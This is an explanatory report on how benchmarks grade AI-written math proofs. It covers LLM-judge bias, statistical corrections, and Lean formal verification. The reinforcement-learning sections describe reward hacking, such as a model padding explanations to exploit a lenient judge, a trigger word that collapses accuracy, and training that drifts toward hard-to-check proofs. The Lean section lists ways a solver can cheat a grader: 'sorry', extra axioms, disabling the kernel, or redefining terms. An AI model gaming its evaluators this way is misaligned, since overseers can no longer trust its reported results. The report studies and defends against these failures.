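As judges, Gemini raised its own score by 11 points and Claude raised its own by 12. But Gemini raised Claude's score by 19, which shrank Gemini's lead over Claude from 27 points to 20. If Gemini favored itself over Claude, that lead should have grown. General leniency explains this better, since a lenient judge can give back more points when the proofs are worse, and GPT-5.4's proofs had almost no points left to gain.

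Gemini may still slightly favor its own proofs. It awarded 44% of the points that human graders had deducted from its own proofs, compared with 36% for Claude's. When Claude was the judge, the two shares were almost equal. With only 24 proofs per model, a few disputed marks could account for Gemini's difference.

Gonzalez and colleagues separated these effects more carefully. They modeled each LLM judge's score using the experts' score, the judge's usual strictness and a term for each proof to account for anything that raises all judges' scores alike. They then measured how much higher each judge scored proofs from its own model family. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect was +0.033 for Gemini, or about a quarter of a point on the 0–7 scale, and between −0.014 and −0.002 for Claude, DeepSeek and GPT.

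This finding is limited because only Gemini 3.0 Pro graded its own proofs. It was also the only judge with a positive effect. The other judges graded proofs by related models; for example, GPT-5.2 Pro graded proofs by GPT-5 Pro. A model might miss an error in its own proof for the same reason it made the error, and a different model from the same company might not share that weakness. If so, rewriting the proofs in a neutral style would not remove the bias, because it would come from shared mathematical mistakes.

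In an older case, which is also ambiguous, o3-mini gave its own USAMO 2025 proofs far more points than human graders did, but it ranked QwQ, another developer's model, first. The evidence suggests that some judges slightly favor their own proofs, and raw score differences can make this bias look much larger.

### Can a judge grade what it cannot solve?

The usual argument for LLM judges is that checking a proof is easier than finding one, because the judge only has to follow an idea someone else has had. The performance of small models supports this view. They are well behind the leading models at solving hard problems, but within about 11 points of them in Naik and colleagues' grading test. When the prompt included a reference solution, Grayzel found no gap between the best cheap judges and the commercial ones.

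The argument works best for proofs that spell out every step. Natural-language proofs leave steps out, and the judge has to decide whether each missing step is routine, which sometimes means solving the hard part of the problem. For example, a judge has to find the dead end on its own to reject the flawed solution to the Shortlist problem about friendships. Ospanov and colleagues point out that without a reference solution, a judge must both derive a solution and grade the attempt. This may be why even the best judges agreed less with experts on their planted errors when working without the documents.

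Ma and colleagues tested the connection more directly and found that, without documents, o3 overmarked proofs more on problems it could not solve well itself. Harder problems also tend to attract worse proofs, which leave more room for overmarking, so solving ability may not explain the whole difference. Outside proof grading, Krumdick and colleagues (2025, cited by Gonzalez and colleagues) similarly found that LLM judges fail on questions beyond their own ability.

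Models that are better at solving problems are not always better at grading proofs. In the USAMO table, GPT-5.4 was both the best solver and the best judge of the three models, but Claude Opus 4.6 graded more accurately than Gemini 3.1 Pro despite being a much weaker solver. In QEDBench, Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the best proofs, with a pass rate of 86.4%, but GPT-5.2 Pro's scores tracked the experts' more closely than Gemini's did.

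Kong and colleagues found that better proof writers tend to reject more proofs, both valid and invalid, which suggests why skill at writing proofs may not make a judge better at grading them. Mathematical ability helps a judge find a flaw, but deciding whether a grader should forgive it also depends on the standards of the contest or course.

GPT-5 accepted wrong proofs of two hard USAMO problems even when it had a reference solution, which can make up for some of a judge's missing ability. Mahdavi and colleagues had found leading models over 90% accurate on ProofBench, but saw this failure only when they moved to hard problems on which every candidate proof was wrong.

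## How do grading errors distort benchmark scores and training?

A judge's mistakes change a benchmark score by an amount that depends on the solver. Suppose that a share $p$ of a solver's proofs are correct, and let $\alpha$ be the judge's false acceptance rate and $\beta$ its false rejection rate. The judge passes $1-\beta$ of the correct proofs and $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, so the benchmark reports a pass rate of

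$$R=(1-\beta)\,p+\alpha\,(1-p).$$

On QEDBench, the university-level test, DeepSeek-V3 had $\alpha=0.396$ and $\beta=0.123$. With the experts' pass rate of $p=67.7\%$, the formula gives $0.877\times0.677+0.396\times0.323\approx0.722$, which matches the 72.2% that Gonzalez and colleagues report for this judge. The judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel at this value of $p$, but not at most others.

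The table shows the benchmark scores that solvers of different strength would receive if the error rates stayed the same. Llama 4 Maverick's false acceptance rate was 74.8%, and its overall pass rate of 90.2% implies a false rejection rate of about 2.5%.

| Proofs that are correct | Reported by DeepSeek-V3 | Reported by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 75% |
| 20% | 49% | 79% |
| 50% | 64% | 86% |
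| 67.7% | 72% | 90% |
| 95% | 85% | 96% |
| 100% | 88% | 98% |

The formula is equivalent to $R=\alpha+Jp$, where $J=1-\alpha-\beta$ is Youden's J, a measure of test quality. With DeepSeek-V3 as the grader, $J$ is 0.48, so a true gap of 10 points between two solvers shrinks to about 5, and a benchmark would need roughly four times as many proofs to detect it. With Llama 4 Maverick, the gap shrinks to about 2 points.

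Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the error in a solver's measured score changes sign when its true score is $p=\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the rate at which the judge accepts wrong proofs and $\beta$ is the rate at which it rejects correct ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, this point is 76%. Solvers below it look better than they are, and those above it look worse. A judge can match the experts' average simply because the solvers in the test happen to be near this point.

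### Can a formula correct the score?

If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true share:

$$p=\frac{R-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges. Experts first grade a calibration set of proofs to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If DeepSeek-V3 then passes 60% of a new solver's proofs, the corrected score is $(0.60-0.396)/0.481$, or about 42%.

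Dividing by $J$ also magnifies any uncertainty in the error rates. With a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 wrong proofs, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about 13 points either way for that 42%, even if the judge has graded an unlimited number of the solver's proofs. If experts spent the same effort grading 200 of the solver's own proofs, they would get a margin of about 7 points without the judge. The correction saves work only if evaluators can reuse the calibration set for many solvers.

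Reusing one solver's error rates to correct other solvers' scores requires the judge to make errors at the same rate for every solver. Suppose that solvers A and B are both right half the time, but B's mistakes are subtler, so DeepSeek-V3 passes 50% of B's wrong proofs and 39.6% of A's. The raw scores are 64% for A and 69% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 50% and 61%, which roughly doubles the gap between two equally accurate solvers.

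Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case on multiple-choice biology questions. Depending on the judge, $J$ was 0.09 or 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.38 or 0.53 for the other's. A comparison that used the same judge error rates for both models ranked the wrong one higher, with high apparent confidence.

Such differences are likely with proofs. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions to problems with known final answers. The judges recognized fewer correct solutions on hard problems and missed more errors when the solver was stronger. On the USAMO 2025 proofs, o4-mini graded OpenAI's models more leniently than the others. An evaluator who measured a grader's error rates only on easy problems, or on last year's models, would apply the wrong correction to harder problems or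 newer models.

A safer method uses some human grades for every solver. It starts with the human pass rate on a sample of that solver's proofs, then adjusts it based on the difference between the judge's pass rates on the full set and on the sample. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version called PPI++ remained fairly reliable where the shared correction failed. But the method requires experts to grade a new batch of proofs for each solver, which automated grading was meant to avoid.

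### When correct proofs are rare

Suppose 5% of the proofs for a hard set of problems are correct, and a judge passes 90% of those and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 proofs, it passes 45 of the 50 correct ones and 190 of the 950 wrong ones. The benchmark score is 23.5%, and only 19% of the passed proofs are correct.

For 90% of the proofs it accepts to be correct, this judge could accept only 5 of the 950 wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of about 0.5%. No judge in the studies above comes close to that rate. Even with the eight-pass rule, the trained judge from Kong and colleagues accepted 15% of invalid proofs. If it graded this set, only 22% of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

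A grader can have high accuracy even when every proof it passes is wrong. GPT-5 graded 48 USAMO proofs written by GPT-OSS-120B, a much weaker model. All 48 were wrong, and GPT-5 correctly rejected 85% of them but passed the rest. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that people still need to check such verdicts when correct solutions are rare.

This causes trouble for benchmarks because only the problems that few solvers can do distinguish the leading systems. If a judge like these gives a solver its first pass on a famous problem, the pass is more likely to be a grading error than a breakthrough.

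### Picking one proof from many attempts

The same calculation applies to systems that write many proofs and submit one. With 64 independent attempts, each correct 5% of the time, the chance that at least one is correct is $1-0.95^{64}$, or about 96%. But if the system picks at random among the proofs that the judge above passes, its choice is still correct only 19% of the time, and making more attempts doesn't raise that figure.

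Repeated judging doesn't fully solve this, because some errors recur on every pass. Suppose a judge always gives full marks to every correct proof and to one in 50 wrong proofs. If 5% of attempts are correct, about 72% of the proofs with full marks are correct. If only one attempt in 1,000 is correct, that share falls to about 5%. A large search on a very hard problem can therefore end with a wrong proof that got full marks on every pass. NVIDIA's two overrated solutions at the IMO 2026 fit this pattern.

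A selector also needs to be able to submit nothing when no attempt is good enough. The proofs ProofGrader picked from 16 attempts were nearly as good as the best available. But Mahdavi and colleagues note that only 14 of the 29 problems in that test had any attempt worth at least 6 points. On the other 15, even choosing the best attempt returns an incomplete proof.

Selecting among attempts can also change how solvers compare. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter the attempts of two Gemma 2 models, the performance gap between them shrank by 75.7%, because the smaller model's errors were easier to detect. These were final-answer tasks, but a benchmark that lets each system select its best proof would also measure the solver and the judge together.

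### When the judge's score becomes the reward

In reinforcement learning, unlike in the examples so far, the judge's scores change how the solver writes proofs. In GRPO, a common method, the solver writes a group of proofs for each problem and the judge scores them. Training then makes the proofs that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Because only differences within a group matter, a judge that gives every proof one point too many does no harm. Random errors mostly just slow learning, because they reduce the average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong proof from 1 to $J$. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a model that reached 72.0% on a set of short-answer problems after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards.

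Errors that depend on something the solver can control are more dangerous. If a judge tends to pass wrong proofs with a certain feature, those proofs get above-average rewards, the solver writes more of them, and the false acceptance rate rises during training. In one arithmetic experiment in the survey, a checker wrongly accepted any response that contained a particular word, and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When another trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

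Grading errors distort training more on hard problems. Suppose a solver writes 16 proofs, all wrong, and the judge has a 5% chance of passing each one. The chance that at least one passes is 56%. If exactly one passes, it receives the same strong reinforcement as a lone correct proof would, and everything the solver learns from that problem comes from the judge's mistake.

A model can exploit a judge during training without anyone noticing, since the reward keeps rising. To observe this directly, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task for *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* in which a program can compute the true quality of an explanation. A small model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, and the program can identify exactly which facts determined the decision. One lenient judge checked whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision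 but did not penalize irrelevant ones.

After 150 training steps against this lenient judge, the model's judged score was 0.940, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only three mattered. When the exact program supplied the reward instead, the true score rose to 0.871. Training against the lenient judge also harmed the model in all ten replication runs, although the amount varied and was statistically clear in only seven.

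The same experiment included a judge that checked only whether the model stated the right decision, much like final-answer matching. The model nearly always did, so every response in a group got the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

### What happened with QED-Nano

*QED-Nano* is the most detailed public test of using a proof grader as a reward. The team first trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then used reinforcement learning on olympiad problems. Following ProofGrader's method, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, used that scheme to score each proof from 0 to 7. Partial credit lets the model being trained learn from problems where none of its proofs is complete.

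The solver wrote 16 proofs for each of 64 problems per training step, so the team wanted a small judge to grade the 1,024 proofs. To choose it, they subtracted each problem's average score before comparing judges, since a constant bias doesn't affect training. On 438 proofs with human grades, a prompt that required strict adherence to the marking scheme reduced GPT-OSS-20B's average error from 1.43 points to 1.21. On a second set, a model six times larger was hardly any better.

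The table shows average scores before and after reinforcement learning. Gemini 3 Pro graded the two proof benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-Bench proofs | 20.4% | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| ProofBench | 19.5% | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 55.8% | 57.5% | 67.5% |

Reinforcement learning added almost nothing on the first benchmark and nearly 12 points on the second. The short-answer score rose by 10 points. Exploiting a proof judge can't raise that score, which depends on the final answer, so the solver probably did improve. But some of the gain may have come from learning to finish, because early in reinforcement learning about 60% of the attempts ran out of space.

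An experienced evaluator on the team also read a sample of the proofs and found no clear evidence of reward hacking, in which the solver learns to get higher scores from the judge without improving its proofs. The evaluator and Gemini 3 Pro agreed on most problems. They disagreed most on a proof for an IMO 2025 geometry problem, written by a version of the system that revises its own work. Gemini gave the proof 7 points, while the evaluator gave it 0. The proof replaced geometry with pages of algebra, used one letter for two different quantities, and skipped a long simplification described as straightforward.

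*QED-Nano* doesn't treat this as deliberate, because other models tried similar calculations on the same problem. But training can favor proofs that are hard to check whether or not the solver intends it. The evaluator called the model's strong preference for heavy computation in geometry its main stylistic weakness. For another long coordinate proof, the evaluator accepted the LLM judge's verdict because the calculation was so complex. The human check was therefore weakest on the kind of proof where exploitation would be hardest to detect.

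### Counter-measures

*DeepSeekMath-V2* rewards the solver for reporting its own errors. During training, the solver writes a proof and then an assessment of it. The verifier's score for the proof makes up 76% of the reward. The other 24% depends on whether the solver predicted that score and whether a separate check finds its assessment sound. If the verifier gives the proof 0, the solver earns nothing if it rated the proof complete, but up to 0.24 if it correctly explained the flaw.

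This works only as well as the verifier does. If the verifier wrongly gives a flawed proof full marks, the solver can earn up to 1 by claiming the proof is correct but only 0.76 by admitting the flaw. Shao and colleagues therefore retrained the verifier between rounds on new, hard-to-judge proofs so it could keep up with the solver. The experts' grades for the final system's competition proofs are better evidence than the paper's results on 91 in-house problems, because the team's own verifier graded the latter.

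Developers can also check for exploitation during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the solver's responses to unfamiliar test prompts every 20 steps, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. A constant gap between their scores could reflect a difference in strictness, but a widening gap suggests that the solver is learning the training judge's preferences. This method misses errors that both judges share, which is a concern for proofs because even the strongest judges pass some wrong ones.

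*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in medicine and science, gains from training with weak judges as the reward did not carry over to a panel of stronger models. Stronger judges reduced the exploitation but did not end it, and even with them, training made responses more complete but less accurate and less concise. A proof marking scheme that mostly lists things that should be present could have a similar effect, because a solver could learn to state every milestone without justifying it.

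Another approach is to search for a judge's weaknesses and retrain it to resist them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this reduced the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42, but a new search found other inputs that the retrained judges often accepted. The survey found only seven studies that tested defenses against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

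Mixing in rewards from a trusted grader is more direct, but the trusted grades have to be frequent. In the arithmetic experiments, trusted grades on every tenth step were enough when the flawed checker had only stalled progress, but preventing a collapse took them on every second step. For proofs, the trusted graders would be human experts. At 20 minutes a proof, they would need about 340 hours to grade a single step of QED-Nano's training.

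## Can a proof assistant do the grading instead?

A grader that never accepted a wrong proof would make both benchmarks and training easier. Proof assistants come very close, but they can check only proofs written in their own languages.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean user writes both the statement and the proof in a formal language in which every symbol has one exact meaning. The $abc=1$ problem discussed above starts from the fact that $x^2\ge 2x-1$ for every real number $x$. In Lean, that fact and its proof take four lines:

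```lean
import Mathlib
theorem first_step (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 ≥ 2 * x - 1 := by
  have h : (x - 1) ^ 2 ≥ 0 := sq_nonneg (x - 1)
  nlinarith [h]
```

The first line loads Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users maintain. The second line names the theorem, declares that $x$ is a real number and, after the colon, states the claim. `:= by` starts the proof, with the claim as the goal.

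The third line states that $(x-1)^2\ge 0$, names this fact `h`, and justifies it with `sq_nonneg`, Mathlib's theorem that squares are never negative. The last line calls `nlinarith`, a program that tries to derive an inequality from known ones. It multiplies out the square to get $x^2-2x+1\ge 0$, which rearranges to the goal. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

In Lean, commands like `nlinarith` are called tactics. Tactics are complicated and can have bugs, but nobody has to trust them. A tactic must produce a fully detailed proof, which Lean passes to its kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from Lean's rules. If a bug causes a tactic to produce a faulty proof, the kernel rejects the proof.

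The kernel checks every step, including those that seem obvious. The second solver of the $abc=1$ problem wrote "so we are done" without mentioning that $a+b+c\ge 3$. In Lean, this solver might try to finish with `linarith`, a tactic that only adds and rescales inequalities. It would fail because nothing written so far gives that bound. The solver would have to prove the bound with AM-GM or call a tactic strong enough to find a proof, and either way the finished proof would have no gap.

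### When the solver has to answer in Lean

A benchmark can accept only Lean proofs. Experts settle the formal statement of each problem in advance, and a computer checks each proof against it.

Some companies entered the 2025 IMO using proof assistants. According to Scientific American, the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the six problems, and ByteDance solved four, a silver-medal performance. But the questions had to suit the models' limited formal language, and the models needed days to answer them.

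By 2026, researchers were using the same approach for unsolved problems. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, collected 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. Open problems have no reference solution, so an LLM judge would have to grade them under the conditions in which judges do worst. The solver must instead prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean, in one attempt limited to $300 and 72 hours.

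GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), at costs of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. One of Astra's results concerns the sums $a+b$ of two different numbers from a set of $n$ positive whole numbers. Astra proved that the product of all these sums has more distinct prime factors than any fixed multiple of $\log n$, once $n$ is large enough.

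In less systematic attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more conjectures. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page. Many of those solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

Grading a Lean file safely takes more than running Lean on it, because a solver can cheat. It can leave the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof, add the conjecture as an axiom, or switch off the kernel's check. It can also change a definition. If it redefined "odd" so that no number was odd, it could prove USAMO 2025 Problem 1 in a line, because the claim is only about odd $n$.

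Adamczewski and Bloom therefore use Comparator, a tool from the organization that develops Lean. Comparator checks that the submitted theorem and every definition behind it match trusted copies, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment it runs in. They also have to trust that the formal statements mean what Erdős meant. Fifty of the statements came from a public library. An automated pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

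With these precautions, false acceptances should be extremely rare. But a solver can find a correct argument and still score nothing because it can't write the argument in Lean. Often this is because the argument relies on a standard result that Mathlib lacks, so the solver has to prove that result too. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that, for this reason, their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

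This kind of grading also gives no partial credit. A proof with one `sorry` left scores the same as a blank file. Epoch AI explains that ProofBench, a test by the company Vals AI, is also pass or fail. (It is unrelated to Ma and colleagues' set of the same name.) FrontierMath Erdős gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous open problem, even though mathematicians value such results.

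A Lean score also does not measure how well a solver explains mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that Astra's proofs are correct but say that experts have not yet properly "digested" them. Bloom wrote informal explanations for readers to use until someone prepares full papers.

People who read Lean can still find a correct proof badly written. Caldwell (2026), in *ProofJudge*, studied 218 contributions to Mathlib that reviewers had sent back for revision before accepting. Six LLM judges scored the original and accepted versions on qualities such as clear structure and good use of the library, and rated the accepted version higher in 63.5% to 80.8% of cases, depending on the judge. A benchmark that rewarded good exposition in Lean would therefore need a fallible judge again.

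### Translating a written proof

In a benchmark of natural-language proofs, a language model must first translate each submitted proof into Lean, which then checks the translation. The result is informative about the submitted proof only if the translation preserves both the proof's statement and argument.

According to lecture slides from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, "a green checkmark can still certify the wrong theorem". This can happen when a small change in translation makes a statement trivial. USAMO 2025 Problem 1 asks for one $N$ that works for every odd $n>N$. Suppose the translator swaps the order and writes that for every odd $n$ there is an $N$ such that, if $n>N$, the digits of $n^k$ in base $2n$ are large. This is trivially true, because if we choose $N=n$, the condition $n>N$ never holds. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this version.

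Lean's conventions can also cause translation errors. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, for example, so $2-5$ is 0 unless the translator declares the numbers to be integers.

A benchmark can mostly avoid this problem because experts can translate its fixed list of statements once and check the translations. The problem is harder to avoid when a system produces many new theorems. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of them, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

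Researchers are therefore trying to automate that check. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) tests methods for deciding whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) includes a test that changes one number in a written problem and checks whether the translator makes the same change in the Lean version.

### A certificate for a different proof

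Even with the right statement, Lean can end up checking an argument that the solver never made. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true claim, that

$$p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1\ge 0\quad\text{for } x\ge -1.$$

The proof uses the factorization $p(x)=(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and the claim that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, because at $x=0$ the product is $-1$ while $p(0)=1$. The correct factorization is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When Bastounis and colleagues asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorization, and Lean accepted the result. A grader that relied only on Lean's result would have passed the original, incorrect proof.

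This happens because the translating model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and no step compares the code with the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by proving the theorem in some other way. LLM judges also sometimes repair the proofs they grade, but this procedure rewards the model for doing so.

The same thing would happen with the $abc=1$ problem. A translator working on the second proof would find that Lean rejects the last step, add AM-GM and get a valid proof. It could do the same for the third solver, who falsely claimed that $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each at least 1. All three proofs would then pass, even though only the first is complete. If the solvers had written the Lean themselves, the second and third would have needed to find the missing argument to pass.

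A translator can also replace a correct argument with a different one. In another test, Bastounis and colleagues supplied a correct proof that the trace of $A^2$ is nonnegative for a real symmetric matrix $A$. The written proof first changes to a basis in which $A$ is diagonal. The Lean version skips that step and writes the trace as a sum of squares of the matrix's entries. The change does no harm here because both proofs are correct, but Lean still checked a different proof from the one supplied.

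OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, is a much larger example. It shows that a solution can "blow up", or become infinite in finite time, and comes as both a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a function using $m+4$ derivatives of another. The closest Lean result needs $m+5$, which makes it weaker. Bastounis and colleagues also found that the paper's bound on the fluid's pressure takes a different form in Lean and has a substantially different proof there.

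They don't claim that the paper is wrong. The Lean proof establishes the main theorem but not every lemma as the paper states it, so the paper still needs ordinary refereeing. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the difference, but a grader has to judge the written proof.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. Their claim is about handling every possible text, so we can't infer from it how often a translator would misread an olympiad proof, which usually has a short statement and familiar vocabulary.

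Translators may also change the argument because Lean's library lacks theorems it needs. GPT-6.2 Astra produced a Lean proof of a 2006 theorem by Agata Smoktunowicz, which says that a certain measure of growth for algebraic systems never falls strictly between 2 and 3. *GPT-6.2 Astra liefert Lean-Beweis für ein Mathe-Theorem* (Schock, 2026) reports that the proof took 94 minutes and about $21.58, and that Vals AI believes it was the first formal proof of the theorem. *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the published proof needed three theorems missing from the library, so the model found another route. The result is impressive as mathematics, but it did not check the published proof.

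### When the translation fails

If Lean accepts no translation of a written proof, the proof may be wrong, or the translator may have failed to formalize a correct one. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal et al., 2026) measured how often the second happens with advanced mathematics. Experts wrote and reviewed Lean statements for 341 theorems from 24 sources, mostly university course materials. Nine models then received each statement with its written proof and had up to $200 per theorem to produce a Lean proof.

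GPT-6 Astra did best, with 281 successes. All nine models succeeded on 129 theorems, and none succeeded on 59. The written proofs come from teaching materials, so almost all of them are presumably correct. A benchmark that used Astra to translate the proofs and treated every failure as a wrong proof would reject 60 of the 341 proofs, or about 18%.

Arnal and colleagues found that the branch of mathematics mattered less than whether a model could build the definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacked. Astra introduced new definitions in 73% of its successful solutions, and 94% of the code its proofs depended on was supporting material. The written proof may take half a page because its reader already knows that material.

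Letting the translator use tools and revise its work matters even more. On the 230 tasks with a single proof to fill in, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 71% of the time when it could search the library, run Lean and revise its code, but 2.6% of the time when it had to answer in one reply. The written proofs were the same in both tests, so the extra failures can't be evidence that the proofs are wrong.

Success rates are rising quickly. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 49 of the 56 hard tasks that Vals AI drew from the set, and GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 each solved 48. Olympiad proofs should need fewer new definitions than these tasks, because the problems use little specialized vocabulary. But the way people write proofs can also cause trouble. *LeanSide* (2026), a study of students' proofs, notes that these are often fragmented and out of order, while most translation benchmarks assume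 a finished, well-organized text.

### Checking one step at a time

A translator has less freedom to replace an argument if it has to translate each step separately. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) applies this idea to Euclid's geometry by dividing each written proof into segments before translating it. *LeanTutor* (2026) goes through a student's proof line by line, but it assumes a small collection of theorems, each with at least one correct proof available in both English and Lean.

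*LeanPRM* builds its training data by having a model write each Lean step together with a matching English explanation, instead of translating existing proofs. The model is instructed not to cover several English claims with one powerful tactic, because the tactic could fill a gap in the English unnoticed.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, combine an LLM judge with Lean checks of single steps. Their system looks for the first error in a proof:

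1. A language model splits the proof into small steps and records what is known and what remains to be shown before and after each one.
2. It rates how suspicious each step looks, then selects the earliest suspicious step and a few before it.
3. It turns each selected step into an explicit claim, such as "given these facts, this inequality follows", and translates the claim into Lean.
4. A separate check rates how faithful the translation is.
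5. If the rating is high enough, the system tries to prove the claim in Lean or, for a step that looks wrong, to prove its negation or find a counterexample.
6. The language model combines the results and names the first faulty step, if there is one.

The system checks simple numerical claims with an ordinary calculator program instead of Lean. If it runs out of time or can't produce a faithful translation, it records the result as inconclusive and doesn't count it against the proof.

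The faithfulness rating is

$$S_{\text{faith}}=\sqrt{S_{\text{prem}}\cdot S_{\text{conc}}}\cdot S_{\text{hol}},$$

where the three terms, each between 0 and 1, measure how well the translation preserves the premises, the conclusion and the meaning of the step as a whole. A translation that kept the conclusion but lost half of the premises would score at most about 0.71. Lean can't calculate these terms, because they compare Lean code with English, so this part of the system can still make mistakes.

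Wang and colleagues tested the method on 350 olympiad-style proofs in algebra and number theory. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 found the exact first error, or correctly reported that there was none, and how often it correctly judged whether the proof was valid.

| Method | Exact first error | Valid or invalid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 judging directly | 72.3% | 88.3% |
| Small steps, no formal checks | 73.4% | 88.0% |
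| Formal checks with a weaker faithfulness filter | 70.9% | 86.3% |
| Full system | 81.4% | 93.7% |

The formal checks account for most of the improvement, but only when the system filters out unfaithful translations. With a weaker filter, the system did slightly worse than the plain judge. The full system also raised accuracy in finding the exact first error from 75.0% to 84.5% on 200 university-level proofs. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the olympiad result rose from 53.7% to 74.0%, but splitting the proof into small steps was enough to reach 71.1%.

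GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote all the proofs in these tests. Newer solvers make subtler mistakes, and the olympiad set has no geometry or combinatorics, so the gains may not carry over to current benchmarks.

Step-by-step checking also handles false steps better than skipped ones. Lean can refute the false claim in the third $abc=1$ proof with a counterexample. In the second proof, the last step is true but its justification is missing. If the translator lists $abc=1$ among the known facts, a good prover will find the AM-GM argument and pass the step. If the translator leaves $abc=1$ out because the solver never used it there, the claim becomes false at $a=b=c=\tfrac12$. Both results are correct for the statements Lean was given, but whether the solver had to write the missing line depends on the contest's standards, which Lean doesn't contain.

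### What would cheap translation leave for graders?

Many of these difficulties arise because translators are slow, expensive or careless, but translators are improving fast. In May 2026, a paper from Meta that claimed to formalize 26 textbooks was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In September, Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that the formalization worked. By November, Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours.

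That month, the start-up Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages that nobody had fully understood. A Lean-style formal check also confirmed Harald Helfgott's 500-plus-page proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Quanta Magazine now considers the formalization of all known mathematics inevitable. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company will release more Lean proofs for its October results as it obtains them.

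While formalizing the classification, Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all of them minor and correctable. So translation can expose flaws in a written proof if someone records what the translator had to change. A benchmark could require such a record for every submission. It would show that the translator added the fact $a+b+c\ge 3$ to the second $abc=1$ proof and replaced a false claim in the third with AM-GM.

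This would make errors much easier to find, but a grader would still have to decide how many points to deduct for each one. The two records describe nearly the same repair, although the two proofs may deserve different marks. A benchmark could also write the milestones in a marking scheme as Lean statements and award points for each one a solver proves. But like any marking scheme, these milestones would favor solvers who take the expected approach.

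If formal proofs become easy to produce, they could also help LLM judges. Once a system has proved a new theorem in Lean, a judge can use that proof as a reference solution, which research problems usually lack.

Readers also want a proof they can follow, with credit to earlier work. In the October 2026 round of First Proof (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten research problems, but reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of its solutions.

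## How do benchmarks grade proofs in 2026?

People take part in grading in all five of the recent tests below, but the amount of human work varies enormously.

| Test | Who grades | What they grade with | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam 2025 | The contest's own graders | The contest's marking schemes | All the grading |
| USAMO 2026, run by MathArena | Three LLM judges | Schemes drafted by a model and revised by people | Review every proof |
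| IMO 2026, run by Anthropic | Three LLM judges | Schemes written by a model and checked against public solutions | Grade 6 of 24 proofs |
| First Proof, June 2026 | Two or three specialists per proof | Four possible verdicts, no marking scheme | All the grading |
| First Proof, October 2026 | About thirty specialists in total | Separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution | All the grading |

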